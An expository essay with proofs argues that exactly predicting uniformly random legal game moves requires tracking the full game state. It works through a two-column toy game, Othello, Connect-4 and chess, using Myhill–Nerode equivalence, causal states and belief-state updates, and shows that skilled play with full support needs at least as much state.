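# Why predicting random legal play demands more world state than predicting skilled play

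## Game transcripts, hidden state and the claim

A sequence model is a program that takes a list of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Large language models do this with fragments of text. Researchers also train much smaller sequence models on the records of board games, where each symbol is a move. Unlike ordinary text, a game record determines an exact position, which anyone can compute and compare with what the model has learned.

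The records come either from tournament players, who choose moves to win, or from a computer that picks at random among the legal moves and can generate millions of games this way. Researchers often claim that a network learns more about the board from the random games. Their argument is about the information needed to predict moves, and it combines a theorem with an unproven assumption about how networks learn.

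### Learning from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, set up the training task that much later work has reused. They used Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on an 8×8 board. They treated each game as a sentence and each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc as a word, so that A4 became word number 4 and H6 word number 58. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It took the history (the list of moves so far) as input and produced a next-token distribution, which here means 60 probabilities, one for each square where the next disc might go. The network made a prediction after every move, so a single game supplied many training examples.

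Training then compares each prediction with the move that in fact came next. If the network gave that move probability q, its surprise is −log₂ q bits. Othello's opening player has four legal moves, so a network that gives each of them 1/4 takes 2 bits of surprise whichever one turns up. Had it given the actual move 1/2, the surprise would have been 1 bit; with 1/1000 it would have been about 10. The average of these surprises over all moves is the cross-entropy loss, and training consists of many small adjustments to the network's weights, each in a direction that lowers it. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which only rescales the number.)

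For any given history the expected loss splits into two terms:

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P is the true distribution of the next move and Q is the network's. H(P), the entropy, is the surprise that remains even for a predictor with the correct probabilities. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits due to wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when Q equals P. A predictor therefore achieves the lowest loss by matching how often each move follows the history, regardless of whether the moves are good.

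The input does not show the state of the game, meaning everything about the current position that affects which continuations are legal. In Othello, the state is the contents of all 64 squares and the side to move. The input also lacks the board's geometry. The network starts with a random vector for each square, and nothing in the set-up marks any two squares as neighbours.

Calling the state "hidden" is slightly misleading, because the rules contain no chance and the history therefore fixes the state completely. A short program can recover it by replaying the game. But the network starts with neither the program nor the rules. It has to learn all the structure of the game from statistical regularities in the move sequences, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out in its discussion of Othello.

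### Rules and policy

Two separate things produce a transcript. One is the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, a study of networks trained on several variants of Othello, define a game as a starting board, a validation rule V and an update rule U. The validation rule turns a board into its legal set, the moves that a player may make there. The update rule turns a board and a move into the next board. Nothing in this definition determines which of the legal moves a player will pick. That is the job of the policy, which assigns a probability π(m | s) to each move m in state s. The probability of a whole game is then a product:

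P(m₁, m₂, …, m_T) = π(m₁ | s₀) · π(m₂ | s₁) · … · π(m_T | s_{T−1}), where s_t = U(m_t, s_{t−1})

The rules enter this product through the states, which U updates after every move, and through the zeros, since π(m | s) must be zero for any move outside V(s). Everything else in the numbers comes from the policy. (Real players also have habits and opponents, so their choices can depend on more than the position, but the simple form will do for now.)

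Uniform legal play is the policy that gives each legal move the same probability. With K legal moves, the correct prediction is 1/K for each of them and zero for the rest. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give this as the distribution that a network learns from such games. Skilled play is any policy that favours moves serving a goal, such as winning, so the correct prediction depends on both what the rules forbid and what the players avoid. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) say that next-token training on good chess games does not let a network distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones, since both hardly ever occur.

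Because the rules are separate from the policy that chooses moves, an experimenter can change the policy while keeping the rules fixed. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions from move lists, does this with a test set of games whose moves are chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones. This tests whether networks can still track the position when the games no longer resemble human play.

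### A game with nine states

Othello is too big to work through by hand, so the mathematics here uses a much smaller game. It has two columns that hold two discs each. A move is L or R and drops a disc into the left or right column. A full column takes no more discs, so the game ends after four moves, when both columns are full. It is a smaller relative of "cumulative Connect-4", a seven-column game that Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use for the same purpose in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

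The state is the pair (i, j), with i discs on the left and j on the right. There are nine states.

| State (i, j) | Histories that lead to it | Legal set |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | the empty history | L, R |
| (1, 0) | L | L, R |
| (0, 1) | R | L, R |
| (2, 0) | LL | R |
| (1, 1) | LR, RL | L, R |
| (0, 2) | RR | L |
| (2, 1) | LLR, LRL, RLL | R |
| (1, 2) | RRL, RLR, LRR | L |
| (2, 2) | the six complete games | none |

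Nineteen histories thus lead to nine states. Under uniform legal play, the games LLRR and RRLL each have probability 1/4, because their last two moves are forced, and the other four games have probability 1/8 each. If a player instead chooses L with probability 0.9 whenever both columns are open, LLRR has probability 0.81 and RRLL has probability 0.01. The same six games remain possible because both policies have full support, meaning they give every legal move a probability above zero.

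The word "random" is ambiguous here. Li and colleagues describe their random Othello games as uniform samples from the leaves of the game tree, that is, from the complete games. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a follow-up on the same network, describes the same data as games in which each move is chosen uniformly from the legal ones. These are different policies. In the two-column game, if all six complete games were equally likely, R would follow an opening L two times in three, because two of the three games that begin with L continue with R. Under uniform legal play, R would follow half the time. Nanda's description fits the trained network better, because he found that it gave all the legal moves in a position nearly the same log-probability, around −2 in the games he examined (roughly one chance in seven), compared with about −11 for illegal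 moves.

### The rules of Othello

The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* specify that the game starts with two black and two white discs in the four central squares, and that Black moves first. Each move must place a disc so that at least one unbroken line of enemy discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour. The enemy discs in these lines are outflanked, and the player must flip all of them. Discs that end up between two enemy discs because of those flips stay as they are. A player must move if able to outflank a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty, and the colour with more discs wins.

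One move can therefore recolour discs on the far side of the board. If a white disc stands on A1, black discs fill B1 to G1, and White plays H1, all six black discs turn white, and the transcript records only "H1". A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but a disc's colour depends on which later moves flipped it, and whether a move is legal depends on those colours. In Othello the same discs placed in a different order can leave a different board, unlike in the two-column game, where counting the Ls and Rs is enough. Nanda judges the position much harder to compute than in chess, where pieces keep their colour.

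### The claim and the three questions in it

Balogh and Jelasity explain that they included random chess games in their training data because earlier work had found that networks trained on random games learn the true world model better than networks trained on curated ones. This is the usual form of the claim, which arose from a comparison of Othello networks trained on random games with those trained on tournament games. Vafa and colleagues later reported a difference in the same direction for Othello and for routes through Manhattan.

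Under uniform random legal play, the correct prediction gives every legal move equal probability. The players have no favourite openings or good habits for a network to exploit, so a network that has the position wrong will sooner or later give probability to an illegal move or withhold it from a legal one, which raises its loss. When the players are skilled, a network can also lower its loss by learning what they tend to do, and may get quite far with the board only half worked out. Nanda suspects that "a bunch of dumb heuristics" would need far fewer resources than a full board representation and would work passably, though with worse performance. He also notes that the network trained on good Othello games seems to represent the board much less accurately.

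That is plausible, but it runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Exact prediction requires a summary that keeps enough of the history to compute the correct next-token distribution after every possible history. How much it must keep depends only on the data, not on any network, so the question can be settled mathematically. Vafa and colleagues prove one relevant result for worlds with finitely many states and fixed transitions. If a predictor gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves after every legal history, then the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. The condition has to cover every legal history because a single correct prediction may not identify the state. In the two-column game, for example, four of the nine states share the legal set {L, R}.

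Trained networks are close to exact at best, and a predictor can be close to optimal without having most of the state. Chawla and colleagues score their networks on a scale where 0 means spreading probability evenly over every move in the game's vocabulary and 1 means matching the true distribution, and their network for standard Othello averages 0.995. A high score alone doesn't show that a network has nearly all of the state. In cumulative Connect-4, for example, suppose each of the seven columns has room for 1,000 discs and a predictor always assigns 1/7 to each column. It contains no information about the board, yet its predicted move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. How much tracking the state reduces a predictor's loss depends on the game and the policy, and the reduction can be tiny even where exact prediction needs the whole state.

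Only experiments can show what a trained network learns. Training may fail to produce a representation of the state that prediction requires, or it may produce one where something simpler would have been enough. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the phrase "world model" still has no universally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning it usually means a learned model of how actions change the world, paired with a prediction of reward and used for planning, but researchers now also apply it to video generators that have no notion of action. Chawla and colleagues use the narrower sense that has become common in work on the insides of networks, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data.

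*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds conditions to keep that sense from becoming trivial. The function that reads the state out of the network's activations must be simple, because a complex one might compute the state itself. No equally simple function should be able to read the state directly from the input or the output. For the world model to count as causal, some aspect of the network's output must depend on it, since a network could hold a perfect board in one part and compute its predictions from another. The conditions do not require the network to simulate moves.

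They also insist on looking inside the network. They argue that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from move sequences, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues instead use a behavioural definition, which compares the sequences a network can generate after a given history with those the rules allow. Because this definition doesn't refer to activations, a complete table of legal moves would satisfy it.

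## Proof that exact prediction of random legal play fixes the state

When each move is chosen uniformly at random from the legal moves, the correct prediction gives equal probability to every legal move and zero to the rest. This prediction can be computed from the set of legal moves, and the set can be recovered from the prediction by listing the moves with positive probability. A single exact prediction therefore requires knowing the legal set, and it reveals nothing else about the state.

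In the two-column game, a single next-move prediction reveals little about the state, because four states share the legal set {L, R}, two allow only R, and two allow only L. Even if a predictor were right about the next move in every one of these positions, its output at any given moment would still leave two or four possible states.

### Whole continuations

The states come apart further ahead. After the history L, the continuation LL is illegal because it would put a third disc in the left column. After the history R it is legal and has probability 1/4. Two moves are enough to separate all four of the states that share {L, R}:

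| State | Legal continuations of two moves |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | LL, LR, RL, RR |
| (1, 0) | LR, RL, RR |
| (0, 1) | LL, LR, RL |
| (1, 1) | LR, RL |

They also separate (2, 0) from (2, 1), because RR is legal at (2, 0), while at (2, 1) the game ends after one more R. They likewise separate (0, 2) from (1, 2).

In general, the probability of a legal continuation is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

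P(m₁ … m_k | h) = 1/|V(s₀)| × 1/|V(s₁)| × … × 1/|V(s_{k−1})|

Here s₀ is the state after the history h, s₁ is the state after the next move m₁, and so on, and |V(s)| is the number of legal moves in s. An illegal continuation has probability zero. Two histories therefore have the same distribution over futures exactly when they allow the same legal continuations.

One half of the proof follows from the fact that a continuation is legal if and only if its probability is above zero. Two histories that give every continuation the same probability therefore allow the same continuations.

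For the other half, suppose that h and h′ have the same legal continuations, and let m₁ … m_k be any one of them. The legal set just before m_i is the set of moves m for which m₁ … m_{i−1} m is a legal continuation. That set is the same after h as after h′, so its size is too. Every factor in the product therefore agrees, and the two probabilities are equal.

The first half holds for any policy with full support. The second half needs a policy whose probabilities depend only on the legal set, and uniform legal play is one example. Another is a target that Balogh and Jelasity use to train some of their chess networks. They write a move as a starting square followed by a destination square, and the target is uniform over the squares with a movable piece, then uniform over the chosen piece's destinations. If a player's only legal moves are five with the king and one with a pawn, the pawn's move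 has probability 1/2 under this target and 1/6 under uniform legal play. The theorem covers both policies because the legal set determines the probabilities in each.

The consequence for a predictor is easiest to see if it reads the moves one at a time and keeps only a summary, which it updates from the old summary and the new move. Suppose two histories leave it with the same summary. It will then make the same predictions after any continuation of the two, and if those predictions are exact, the histories have the same future and hence the same legal continuations. So an exact predictor of this kind needs at least one separate summary for each state. (A transformer can consult the whole list of moves at every step, so whether it must hold a distinction before that distinction matters is a further question.)

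### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

The relation "allows the same legal continuations" is standard in the theory of formal languages, where a language is a set of strings. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the main theorem about this relation in 1957. Their theorem concerns deterministic finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states, including a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for every state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string takes it to a state marked as accepting. For a game, the strings are move sequences. Vafa and colleagues make every state accepting except one reject state, which the automaton enters at the first illegal move and never leaves.

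Two strings are equivalent if, for every suffix, appending it to both gives either two strings in the language or two strings outside it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton for the language exists exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite. The smallest such automaton, called the minimal automaton, has one state per class and is unique except for the names of its states. For any two of its states, some suffix is accepted from one and rejected from the other.

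The proof resembles the argument about summaries. If an automaton reached the same state after two inequivalent strings, it would give the same answer for both after every continuation, and at least one of those answers would be wrong. It therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. The classes can also serve as the states, because appending the same move to two equivalent histories produces equivalent histories.

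A predictive state is a class of histories that share the same distribution over all futures. Under uniform legal play, two histories share that distribution exactly when they have the same legal continuations, so the predictive states are the states of the minimal automaton, excluding the reject state. The two-column game has nine predictive states, so its minimal automaton has ten states including the reject state. Neither the finished position (2, 2) nor the reject state has a legal continuation, but they remain separate because only the finished position is reached by a legal sequence.

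Predictive states are also called causal states. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), they came out of work on chaotic systems, when researchers adapted a way of grouping past trajectories by their futures to an automata-theoretic setting. *Computational Mechanics* describes how to find them by repeated splitting. The first round groups histories that have the same distribution for the next symbol, the second splits those groups by the distribution of the next two symbols, and each later round looks one symbol further ahead. In the two-column game, the first round gives four groups, one of which is the finished game, and the second gives nine, which no later round splits. In a game with N states, looking N − 1 moves ahead is always enough, because once a round splits no group, no later round will either.

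The finite version of the theorem is enough for chess and Othello, which have finitely many positions. The equivalence proof for uniform legal play also holds with infinitely many predictive states. For example, it applies to pushdown automata, whose memory is a stack of unlimited height. Balogh and Jelasity can include such worlds because they define the true world model only by the set of valid continuations after each sequence.

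### From legal moves to legal games

Vafa and colleagues link legal next moves to legal sequences in their Proposition 2.3, which states that a model m recovers an automaton W if and only if its next-token prediction is exact. Let Lᵂ(q) be the set of non-empty sequences that W accepts from the state q, and let Lᵐ(s) be the set of non-empty sequences that m can generate with positive probability after the history s. The model recovers W if Lᵂ(q) = Lᵐ(s) for every accepting state q and every history s that leads to q. Its next-token prediction is exact, as already described, if it gives positive probability to all legal moves and no others after every legal history.

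If the model recovers W, the two sets agree on sequences of length one, which is exact next-token prediction. Conversely, a sequence is legal when none of its moves leads to the reject state, and the model can generate it when it gives each move positive probability in turn. If the model has exact next-token prediction, these conditions agree at every move, so they agree on the whole sequence.

"Exact" is weaker here than in the proof for uniform legal play. It concerns only which moves get positive probability, so an exact predictor could give one legal move 97% and split the remaining 3% among the others. The proposition is therefore more general and holds for any policy with full support. However, only the result for uniform legal play guarantees that the state alone determines the correct probabilities.

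Networks of this kind give every symbol at least a tiny probability, so applying the definition to a trained network requires a rule for which moves count as accepted. Vafa and colleagues accept a move only if its probability is above a threshold, which they set at 0.01 for Othello. Balogh and Jelasity consider such a threshold ad hoc and instead use soundness, which requires the single move the model selects to be legal after every valid sequence that can continue. Soundness needs no threshold, but a model can satisfy it while tracking much less than the full state. In the two-column game, a player who always picks L until the left column is full and R from then on is sound. This player only has to count the discs in the left column, which takes three summaries instead of nine.

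### Nearly exact prediction

The result doesn't extend to approximate prediction, because a predictor can be nearly exact without having nearly all of the state. The predictor for cumulative Connect-4 that always assigns 1/7 to each column is an example, and one can calculate how badly the approximate version fails.

In a grid with n rows, the two players take turns until all seven columns are full, whether or not someone gets four in a row. A game is a list of 7n column numbers, each from 1 to 7. The state is the number of discs in each column, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states.

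Assigning 1/7 to every column is exactly correct under uniform legal play whenever no column is full. Each column is open at n of its n + 1 possible heights, so the share of states with no full column is (n / (n + 1))⁷:

| Rows (n) | Number of states | States with no full column |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 823,543 | 34.0% |
| 100 | about 1.07 × 10¹⁴ | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | about 1.01 × 10²¹ | 99.3% |

With 1,000 rows, the predictor is exactly right in over 99% of states, even though it does not distinguish between any two of the roughly 10²¹ states. Making the columns taller increases both the number of states it confuses and its score.

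It can take a very long continuation to distinguish two states. For example, two boards with 1,000 rows might differ only in the first two columns, which hold 5 and 3 discs on the first board and 3 and 5 on the second. Any continuation of up to 995 moves is legal on both boards or on neither, so the correct predictions for those moves are identical. If every move is in column 1, the 996th is legal only on the second board.

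Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the Myhill–Nerode interior of the pair. The boundary consists of the sequences that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last move. Checking single predictions can detect a confusion between two states only if the boundary contains a sequence of length one, so they base their tests of trained networks on the boundary. Even in a more ordinary pair of boards that they illustrate, with the same legal moves on both, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves.

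So the theorem's requirement of exact prediction can't be relaxed without specifying where the errors fall. A predictor with a 1% error rate could know nothing about the state if only about 1% of positions are informative. In a game where most pairs of positions differ immediately in their legal moves, a predictor with the same error rate would have to know far more about the state.

### What belongs to the state

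Legal continuations define the state, so the state excludes anything that never affects them, however important it is to the players. In cumulative Connect-4, this includes the colours of the discs. If the first player picks column 1 and the second picks column 2, the board looks different than if they had picked the columns in the opposite order, but the same continuations are legal on both boards. In the usual game, the colours would affect which continuations are legal, because four in a row ends play.

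In Othello, the contents of the 64 squares and the side to move always determine the legal continuations, but late in a game they can include information that the continuations don't depend on. For example, finished games have no legal continuations, so the minimal automaton puts them all in one state, regardless of who won. An exact predictor of random legal play therefore doesn't need to represent the winner.

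In chess, by contrast, the state includes facts that a diagram of the board doesn't show. Under the Laws of Chess of FIDE, the international chess federation, a position repeats only if the same player has the move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves of all the pieces are the same. Two kinds of earlier move can therefore make positions with identical diagrams different states. A pawn that has just advanced two squares may be open to capture en passant, as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next turn. A king that has moved can no longer castle, a joint move with a rook, even if it returns to its original square.

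In chess, castling rights can also make the legal moves after two histories differ only several moves later. After 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 Ke7 3. Ke1 Ke8, every piece is back where it was after 1. e4 e5, and White is again to move. The legal moves are also the same, because White's knight and bishop stand between the king and its rook. But if both games continue with Nf3 a6, Be2 a5, White may castle after the shorter history and not after the longer one, in which the king has moved. The correct predictions for the two histories therefore agree until the fifth move of that continuation, counting each player's moves separately.

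What else the state includes depends on the rules used to generate the data. Under FIDE's laws, a game is drawn when the same position has appeared five times, or when each player has made 75 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move, unless the last move gives checkmate. If the program that generates the random games enforces these rules, the state also includes the number of times each position has occurred and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because both affect which continuations are legal. A player must claim a draw by threefold repetition or the 50-move rule, so those rules alone don't change which moves are legal.

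### Uniform games and uniform moves

All of this assumes that the players pick each move uniformly, not that every complete game is equally likely. Researchers who test software face the same choice when they generate random runs of a program. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* (Denise, Gaudel and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with three-step runs. One run has probability 1/2 and another 1/32 when every step is a uniform choice, but both have probability 1/10 when all runs are equally likely.

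They also give the rule for choosing steps so that the complete runs come out equally likely. Adapted to a game, let g(s) be the number of ways to complete the game from the state s. A finished game has g = 1, and for any other state g(s) is the sum of g over the states that its legal moves lead to. The probability of a move m must then be

P(m | s) = g(U(m, s)) / g(s)

where U(m, s) is, as before, the state that the move leads to. In the two-column game, g is 1 for (2, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and therefore 3 for (1, 0). The rule thus reproduces the earlier result that R follows an opening L two times in three.

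These probabilities distinguish more states than the legal set does. Of the four states that share {L, R}, the predictions identify (1, 0) and (0, 1), while (0, 0) and (1, 1) both still give each move a probability of one half. Computing a single correct prediction is also harder, because it involves counting the games that remain.

The predictive states, however, are the same under both ways of sampling. When every complete game is equally likely, each way of finishing the game from s has probability 1/g(s), so two histories have the same future exactly when they allow the same set of completions. That set and the set of legal continuations determine each other, because the legal continuations are the beginnings of the completions, and the completions are the legal continuations that cannot be extended. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite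 Automata* (2026) starts from an automaton and treats the uniform distribution over its accepted strings of a fixed length as a hidden Markov model, a random process that passes through unseen states and emits visible symbols. The unseen part is the path through the automaton, and the distribution is uniform because each accepted string has exactly one path when the automaton is deterministic. For Othello, the required state is therefore the same whether Li and colleagues' description of their random games or Nanda's is right.

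In games where positions can recur, the state must also include the time remaining, because the correct prediction can depend on it. *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, 2020) describes a small circuit that can pass through seven different sequences of states in four steps. Choosing its input at random at each step gives these sequences probabilities between 1/16 and 1/4, and no fixed probabilities for the steps out of each state make all seven equally likely. In one state, the circuit can either stay or move to another state that it never leaves. With r steps to go, there are r + 1 ways to continue, and r of them begin by staying. To make them equally likely, the probability of staying must therefore be r/(r + 1), which is 3/4 with three steps to go and 1/2 with one.

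Balogh and Jelasity remove all games longer than 150 moves from their chess data, including the random games. Even if a program picks every move uniformly, the remaining games are not a sample of uniform legal play, because moves that lead to an early finish become more common among them as move 150 approaches. An exact predictor of these games would have to track the move number as well as the position. In Othello the number of discs on the board shows how many moves the players have made, but the same chess position can occur at different move numbers because pieces can return to where they were.

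## When skilled play needs less state, and when it needs more

When players choose uniformly among legal moves, the predictive states are the states of the game. Predicting skilled players exactly can require less information than the position contains, or more, depending on the player. Comparing these cases requires a general definition of a summary that keeps everything useful for prediction.

### Sufficient statistics

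A statistic is anything one can compute from data, such as the number of moves in a history. It is sufficient for prediction if someone who knows it can't improve the forecast by looking at the rest of the history. In symbols, a statistic T is sufficient if

P(future | h) = P(future | T(h)) for every history h that can occur.

In the two-column game under uniform legal play, the disc counts (i, j), the counts together with the last move, and the complete history are each sufficient. The number of moves alone isn't sufficient, because after two moves the left column may be empty, half full or full.

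A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The counts (i, j) are minimal, but the counts together with the last move are not, because the last move can't be computed from the counts. For example, LR and RL both give (1, 1).

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states of a process are its minimal sufficient statistic for predicting futures of every length. The causal states are sufficient because all the histories in one state give the same distribution over futures. They are minimal because any grouping that mixes histories from two causal states leaves the future more uncertain than it needs to be.

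A rival grouping that predicts as well as the causal states can subdivide them but can't merge them, as the two-column game shows. After two random moves, the position (1, 1) is twice as likely as (2, 0). The next move is equally likely to be L or R at (1, 1), an entropy of 1 bit, and is always R at (2, 0), an entropy of 0. A predictor that separates the two positions therefore has an average uncertainty of 0.67 bits. Merging them leaves only the overall probability of R, which is 2/3, and raises the uncertainty to 0.92 bits.

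The theorem concerns futures of every length, and a coarser grouping may predict the next few symbols just as well. The theorem also assumes a stationary process, whose statistics don't change over time, whereas games begin and end. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that most of their results extend formally to other processes, and in a finite game one can check the grouping argument directly. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, a sufficient summary supports the best prediction strategy under any reasonable loss function, so a summary that is enough to minimize cross-entropy is also enough to minimize wrong guesses.

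### State as a set of predictions

Causal states are classes of histories. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) instead proposes describing a state by predictions about the future. The system receives actions and returns observations. A test is a sequence of actions paired with the observations that might follow, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if someone takes those actions. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if its predictions are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they determine the prediction for every other test.

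Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The "float" action moves it one step left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the step would take it off the end. The "reset" action moves it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the system is reset when already in that position, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a reset gives 1 starts at 1 and, with each further float, becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on, falling towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent actions and observations is enough to determine this probability, because the last reset may lie further back. But it is enough to know the probability that a reset now gives 1 and the probability that it gives 1 after one more float. These are consecutive values in the sequence, and each consecutive pair occurs only once, so the pair identifies how many floats have followed the last reset.

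Updating those two numbers requires a nonlinear rule. The main theorem covers the linear case, in which every other prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the chosen ones. If a system can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an observer maintains probabilities over finitely many hidden states, it also has a linear predictive state representation with no more tests than the smallest such model has states.

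In the two-column game, let the action be a move and the observation be whether that move was legal. The four tests of whether L, LL, R and RR are legal identify all nine states. For example, if L is legal and LL isn't, the left column holds one disc.

These predictions take the moves as given, so it makes no difference who is playing. A network trained on transcripts, however, must predict the moves themselves. The summary it needs therefore depends on the policy as well as the rules.

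### Players who never make some legal moves

Consider a player who always fills the left column first. Every game is LLRR, and only five histories ever occur:

| History | Rest of the game |
|---|---|
| empty | LLRR |
| L | LRR |
| LL | RR |
| LLR | R |
| LLRR | nothing |

There are five predictive states instead of nine, and the number of moves is a sufficient statistic. A predictor can be right every time by counting moves up to four, without representing columns, discs or the rule about full columns. This is the clearest case for the usual claim that predicting skilled play takes less world state.

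The predictor's success also doesn't show that it is right about positions the player avoids. After RR, a predictor that only counts moves still predicts R, which is illegal there. Training on this player's games would never correct the error, because RR never occurs in them. The uniqueness theorem in *Computational Mechanics* has the same limit. It shows that two minimal and equally good predictors must group histories in the same way, except for histories of probability zero.

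Ruling out legal moves doesn't always make the summary a coarser version of the position. Suppose two players take turns, and the first opens with L or R at random, the second always replies in the other column, and the first then plays on top of their own disc. The only games are LRLR and RLRL. They pass through seven of the nine board positions but have eight predictive states, because the next move from (1, 1) is L after LR and R after RL. The players' habits remove two positions that an exact predictor of random play would need, (2, 0) and (0, 2), but split (1, 1), which that predictor could treat as one state. In a larger game, habits like these could add more states than they remove.

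### Players who might make any legal move

If the player who prefers the left column instead chooses L with probability 0.95 whenever both columns are open, the policy has full support and the saving in state disappears.

If a policy has full support, two histories with the same distribution over futures allow the same legal continuations, by the first half of the equivalence proof. Each predictive state therefore contains histories from only one game state, so there are at least as many predictive states as game states. Uniform legal play has exactly as many, so no policy with full support needs fewer, though others may need the same number.

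This follows from the definitions of full support and of a predictive state. It needs no other assumption about how the player chooses, so it holds even if the choices depend on the whole history. Exact prediction of these players' games therefore requires at least as much state as exact prediction of random games, contrary to the usual claim.

The player who chooses L with probability 0.95 confirms it. The table gives the probability of each two-move continuation from the four states where both columns are open:

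| State | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, and an entry is zero exactly when the continuation is illegal. In the other five states, all the remaining moves are forced, and they differ from state to state. The player therefore has nine predictive states, as many as uniform legal play, even though more than 90% of the games are LLRR.

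The next-move prediction doesn't show this, because L has probability 0.95 in all four states in the table. A predictor needs to distinguish these states only because they lead to different predictions later.

### Colours, strength and destinations

A skilled player with full support can require more than the two-column game's minimum of nine predictive states, for example by choosing moves based on features of the position that the rules ignore. Suppose the two players have discs of different colours, and at (1, 1) the first player adds to the column with their own disc with probability 0.95. All other choices are even. The histories LR and RL allow the same legal continuations, but the probability of L is 0.95 after LR and 0.05 after RL, so exact prediction requires ten predictive states.

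Likewise, a player of cumulative Connect-4 who wants four discs in a row will care about little besides the colours. But a winning chess player has reason to watch the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, even in games where it doesn't affect the legal continuations, because the opponent may claim a draw once it reaches 50.

A player's choices can also depend on facts that aren't on the board. At a junction in a city, the legal turns are the same wherever the driver is going, so an exact predictor of random driving can ignore the destination. If the driver takes the shortest route, the destination helps determine the turn. The predictor must then keep the destination in its state for the whole trip if the transcript begins with it, or infer it from the turns so far if the transcript omits it.

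When the relevant fact is hidden, the best a predictor can do is maintain a probability for each possibility. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this distribution a belief state and give the rule for updating it:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Here η is a row listing the current probabilities of the hidden states. For each pair of hidden states, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting the symbol x and moving from the first state to the second. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, which sums the entries of the numerator so that dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the hidden fact never changes during a game, the rule reduces to multiplying the probability of each possibility by the probability of the latest move under that possibility, then rescaling.

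Player strength is a fact of this kind, and researchers have found estimates of it inside chess networks. In the two-column game, suppose one person makes all the moves and L is the better move whenever the columns are level. At (0, 0) and (1, 1), a strong player chooses L with probability 0.95 and a beginner with probability 0.5. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), both choose L with probability 0.5. Half the games come from strong players, but the transcripts don't include the player's strength.

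After an opening L, the probability that the player is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.66. After an opening R, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. The second move does not change these probabilities, because both kinds of player choose it evenly. At (1, 1), the correct probability of L is therefore 0.79 after LR and 0.54 after RL. The position and legal moves are the same in both cases, so an exact predictor also needs to keep track of the opening move.

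When each player has hidden facts of their own, the possible combinations multiply, but a predictor may not have to track every combination. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, model two interacting agents as machines with private memories, where each agent's output is the other's input. They prove that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, those beliefs stay independent, so the observer can keep a separate belief about each agent.

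If the first agent has r memory states and the second has s memory states and x possible actions, a joint belief takes rsx − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take r + sx − 2. With ten memory states each and four possible actions, the joint belief takes 399 numbers and the separate beliefs take 48. Ehrlich and colleagues add that this saving can disappear if the transcript records the actions only coarsely.

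### The best action and the dynamics

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a closely related question: how much of a situation can an agent ignore and still act well? They usually work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent sees the state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, proposed a common framework for merging states. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate its five rules, each of which preserves something different:

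| Preserved by the merger | Best plan in the merged problem |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | optimal in the original |
| Value of every action under every policy | optimal in the original |
| Value of every action under optimal play | optimal in the original |
| The best action and its value | optimal in the original |
| The best action only | may be suboptimal |

The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards usually counting for less. The last rule saves the most memory because it can merge two states whenever the same action is best in both. But it also fails in planning, and an agent that learns by trial and error in the merged problem can settle on a bad policy.

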